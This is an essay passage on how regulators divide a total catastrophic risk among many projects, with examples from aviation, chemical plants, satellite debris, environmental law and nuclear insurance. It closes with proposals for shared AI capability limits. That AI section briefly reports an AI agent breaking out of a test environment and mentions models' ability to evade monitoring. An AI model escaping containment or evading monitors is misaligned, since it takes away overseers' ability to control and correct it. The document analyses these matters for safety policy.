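The limit keeps the total at 1% only while there are 50 facilities. If the field grows to 200 and every facility meets the same limit, the total reaches about 3.9% per century. To bring it back to 1%, the regulator has to cut the limit to about 0.5 in a million. Owners of the first 50 facilities will object that they built to the old standard, but if they keep their allowances, none of the 1% is left for newcomers. A regulator who expects growth can avoid this dispute by allocating only part of the 1% at the start.

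These limits still keep the total within 1% per century if the facilities' risks share causes, but not if the facilities endanger one another. Suppose 50 facilities each carry a risk of 2 in a million a year, and every pair adds a further risk of one in 10 million a year. The 1,225 pairs raise the total from 1% to about 2.2% per century, although every facility still meets its limit when assessed alone.

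Nobody could check such limits against the accident record. Fifty facilities that all just met the limit would have a 99.8% chance of running for 20 years without a catastrophe. If their risks were all ten times the limit, the chance would still be 98%. The regulator therefore has to rely on safety assessments, which can be flawed. If an assessment had a one in a thousand chance of being badly wrong, and the facility would then have a one in a thousand annual risk of catastrophe, that possibility would use up half of the facility's allowance.

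How large the total risk should be is a separate question from how to divide it. A 1% risk of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and dividing that risk carefully among projects doesn't make it acceptable.

### Aircraft, chemical plants and falling satellites

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on certifying large aeroplanes explains how the authorities reached the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour by dividing a larger figure. Historically, serious accidents with operational or airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of them. The authorities decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a budget of one in 10 million per flight-hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 failure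 conditions that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the budget equally among them.

The figure of 100 was an arbitrary assumption, but it let engineers assess each failure condition without waiting for a complete analysis of the aircraft. However, the scheme divides the total risk for one aircraft, not for the world's fleet. If airliners fly 70 million hours a year, a risk of one in 10 million per hour allows seven catastrophic system failures a year, and fourteen if traffic doubles. The actual record is far better, partly because many aircraft do better than the rule requires.

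In *Acceptable risk as a basis for design* (1998), the Dutch engineer Han Vrijling and colleagues present a method that does take the size of the field into account. It starts with a national limit for each kind of activity. The expected number of deaths per year plus three standard deviations must stay below a set figure. The standard deviation measures how much the yearly toll could vary, so including it penalises rare, large accidents more heavily than frequent, small ones. The limit is higher for activities that people choose freely and benefit from.

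Suppose the figure is 3 and there are 1,000 independent chemical plants, each with a probability p per year of an accident that kills N people. If the accidents are rare, the standard deviation for one plant is about N√p. For 1,000 plants it is √1,000 times as large, because the variances of independent risks add up. The expected number of deaths is too small to matter here, so three standard deviations have to stay below 3:

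3 × √1,000 × N√p ≤ 3, and therefore p ≤ 1/(1,000 × N²)

A plant that could kill 10 people is allowed such an accident at most once in 100,000 years, and one that could kill 100 people at most once in 10 million years. With 4,000 plants, the 1,000 in the formula becomes 4,000, so each plant has to be four times as safe to keep the national frequency of such accidents the same.

The formula for 1,000 plants matches a guideline that the Dutch government used for hazardous installations. But the guideline was a fixed number, so it did not tighten automatically as the number of plants grew. Vrijling's method assumes that plants fail independently. A flood striking a whole industrial area could make several fail together, and the yearly toll would then vary more than the formula allows for.

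When a limit applies only to each object, the total risk can still be large, as it can with falling satellites. Most of a satellite usually burns up when it re-enters the atmosphere, but some pieces can reach the ground. American guidelines allow each object up to a one in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone. If a large constellation disposed of 6,000 satellites a year and each one just met the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.6 a year, with a 45% chance of at least one.

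The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reached the same figure of 0.6 casualties a year in an October 2023 report to Congress. Its forecast, for 2035, assumed that companies would launch their planned large constellations and that debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites would survive re-entry. The FAA also estimated an annual chance of about 0.07% that falling debris would bring down an aircraft. SpaceX called the analysis badly flawed and said that its satellites burn up completely, but in 2025 it acknowledged that a 2.5-kilogram piece of one had landed on a farm in Canada in 2024. The true total could still be far below the FAA's estimate, but a regulator who only checked each satellite against its limit would never calculate that total.

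### Adding up effects before an approval

American environmental law once required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable actions. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, set this requirement in 1978 under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes agencies study a project's effects before they approve it and which also governed the American coal leases. In its regulation, the council warned that serious harm could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

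That duty became much narrower in 2025. The council withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including the definition of cumulative effects, effective in April. In May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry oil from a remote part of Utah. The court held that the agency that approved the railway did not have to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage, because those were separate projects that the agency did not regulate. It also told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about how far such a study should reach. Agencies may still consider cumulative effects, but opponents of a project will find it harder to make them do so.

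Even the 1978 rule didn't limit total harm, because NEPA only requires agencies to study effects before they act. The Clean Water Act goes further and requires a state to calculate how much of a pollutant a polluted river or lake can take each day and still meet its quality standard. The state then divides this amount among factories and sewage works, sets aside a part for diffuse sources such as farmland, and keeps a margin of safety for errors in the science. A regulator could divide a catastrophic risk in the same way, but would need a much larger margin, because inspectors can't measure a one-in-a-million risk the way they measure phosphorus in a lake.

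### Comparing the tools

| Tool | What it controls | When the total can still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for each project | Each project's isolated risk | More projects open |
| Cap on numbers | How many projects exist | Existing projects grow or become careless |
| Tradable allowances | The sum of the assessed risks | The assessments are too low |
| Liability and insurance | What a project pays for harm | The harm exceeds what anyone can pay |

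A standard is the easiest of these to enforce, because an inspector only has to look at one project. Its weakness is that total risk still rises as the field adds projects, as with the 200 facilities.

A cap on the number of projects makes sense when regulators can count the projects but can't measure the risk of each one. The World Health Organization authorises only two laboratories to hold the smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. Such a cap depends on a complete inventory. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and some of the virus was still alive. A cap also gives authorised laboratories no reason to be careful.

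Tradable allowances could meet the same total at a lower cost. Suppose one facility can cut its annual risk by one in a million for $1 million, while another would have to spend $10 million to do the same. If the first makes the cut and sells its unused allowance to the second, the total risk is the same and society saves $9 million. The United States has used trading to reduce sulphur dioxide from power stations, where monitors in the chimneys measure emissions.

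No instrument measures the probability of a pandemic, so a regulator would have to rely on calculations. Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory was millions of times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates for laboratories in general. If the regulator accepted calculations like his, a laboratory could sell almost its entire risk allowance, and the buyer could use it for work that carries a real risk. Tradable allowances are therefore a poor fit for fields where experts disagree this much about the risk.

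If a company gives up its place or sells its allowance out of caution under a binding cap, someone else takes it, so the substitution rate is close to 1. The cautious company lowers the total risk only if it cancels the allowance or persuades the regulator to reduce the cap.

Liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that the regulator has missed, but the company can't pay more than it owns. If a company with $10 billion in assets causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims recover at most 1% of their losses, and the company has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer that would have to pay has a reason to inspect the company.

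American nuclear operators partly insure one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the other reactors contribute too, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which creates a pool of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has money at stake in the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry also set up its own institute to inspect plants. But Japan's government puts the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, so an accident on that scale would cost several times what the American pool could cover.

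No insurer could pay for human extinction, but a government could charge projects for the risk in advance. If it valued a life at $10 million, a facility with a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing eight billion people would owe $80 billion a year. Each of the 50 facilities in the earlier example would owe $160 billion a year. Almost no private project could pay that, which suggests that a cap of 1% per century is far more lenient than governments are about ordinary risks to life.

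### Shared limits for AI

The AI companies' frameworks contain no risk budget for the whole industry, even in the clauses that refer to competitors. Late in 2026, some of the companies' leaders began to discuss common limits. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

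Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to loosen them as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

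They argue that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. OpenAI says that after an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models and lost ground to its rivals. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies later agree on a number, but they had not done so when the proposal appeared.

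Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to a limit based on perplexity alone. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

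Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show the problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures below. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss also means better prediction. The score comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss after the first stage of training | Capability score |
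|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan also thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. He also objects that a limit on the first stage might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

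Kaplan suggests that companies also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal wants outside auditors inside the companies to verify the results. These measures could work alongside a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a powerful new model to develop even stronger AI.

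Kaplan's measures would be harder to game than perplexity alone, and the ability to evade monitoring is more closely related to the danger. But both proposals limit what a model can do, without dividing a total risk among developers. Suppose a model at the agreed limit carries an independent 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. Three developers with one such model each would create a total risk of about 0.6% a year, and ten would create about 2%. To keep the total at 0.6% with ten developers, the limit would have to fall until each model carried a risk of about 0.06%. Nobody yet knows how to convert a perplexity or a capability score into such a probability.

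Unlike a fixed division, a common limit could still reduce the total risk, because developers that trust one another to stop have less reason to hurry. That trust depends on inspections and penalties that OpenAI's proposal does not specify. If nine developers stayed at the limit and a tenth secretly exceeded it with a model that carried a 5% annual risk, the total would be 6.7% a year instead of 2%.
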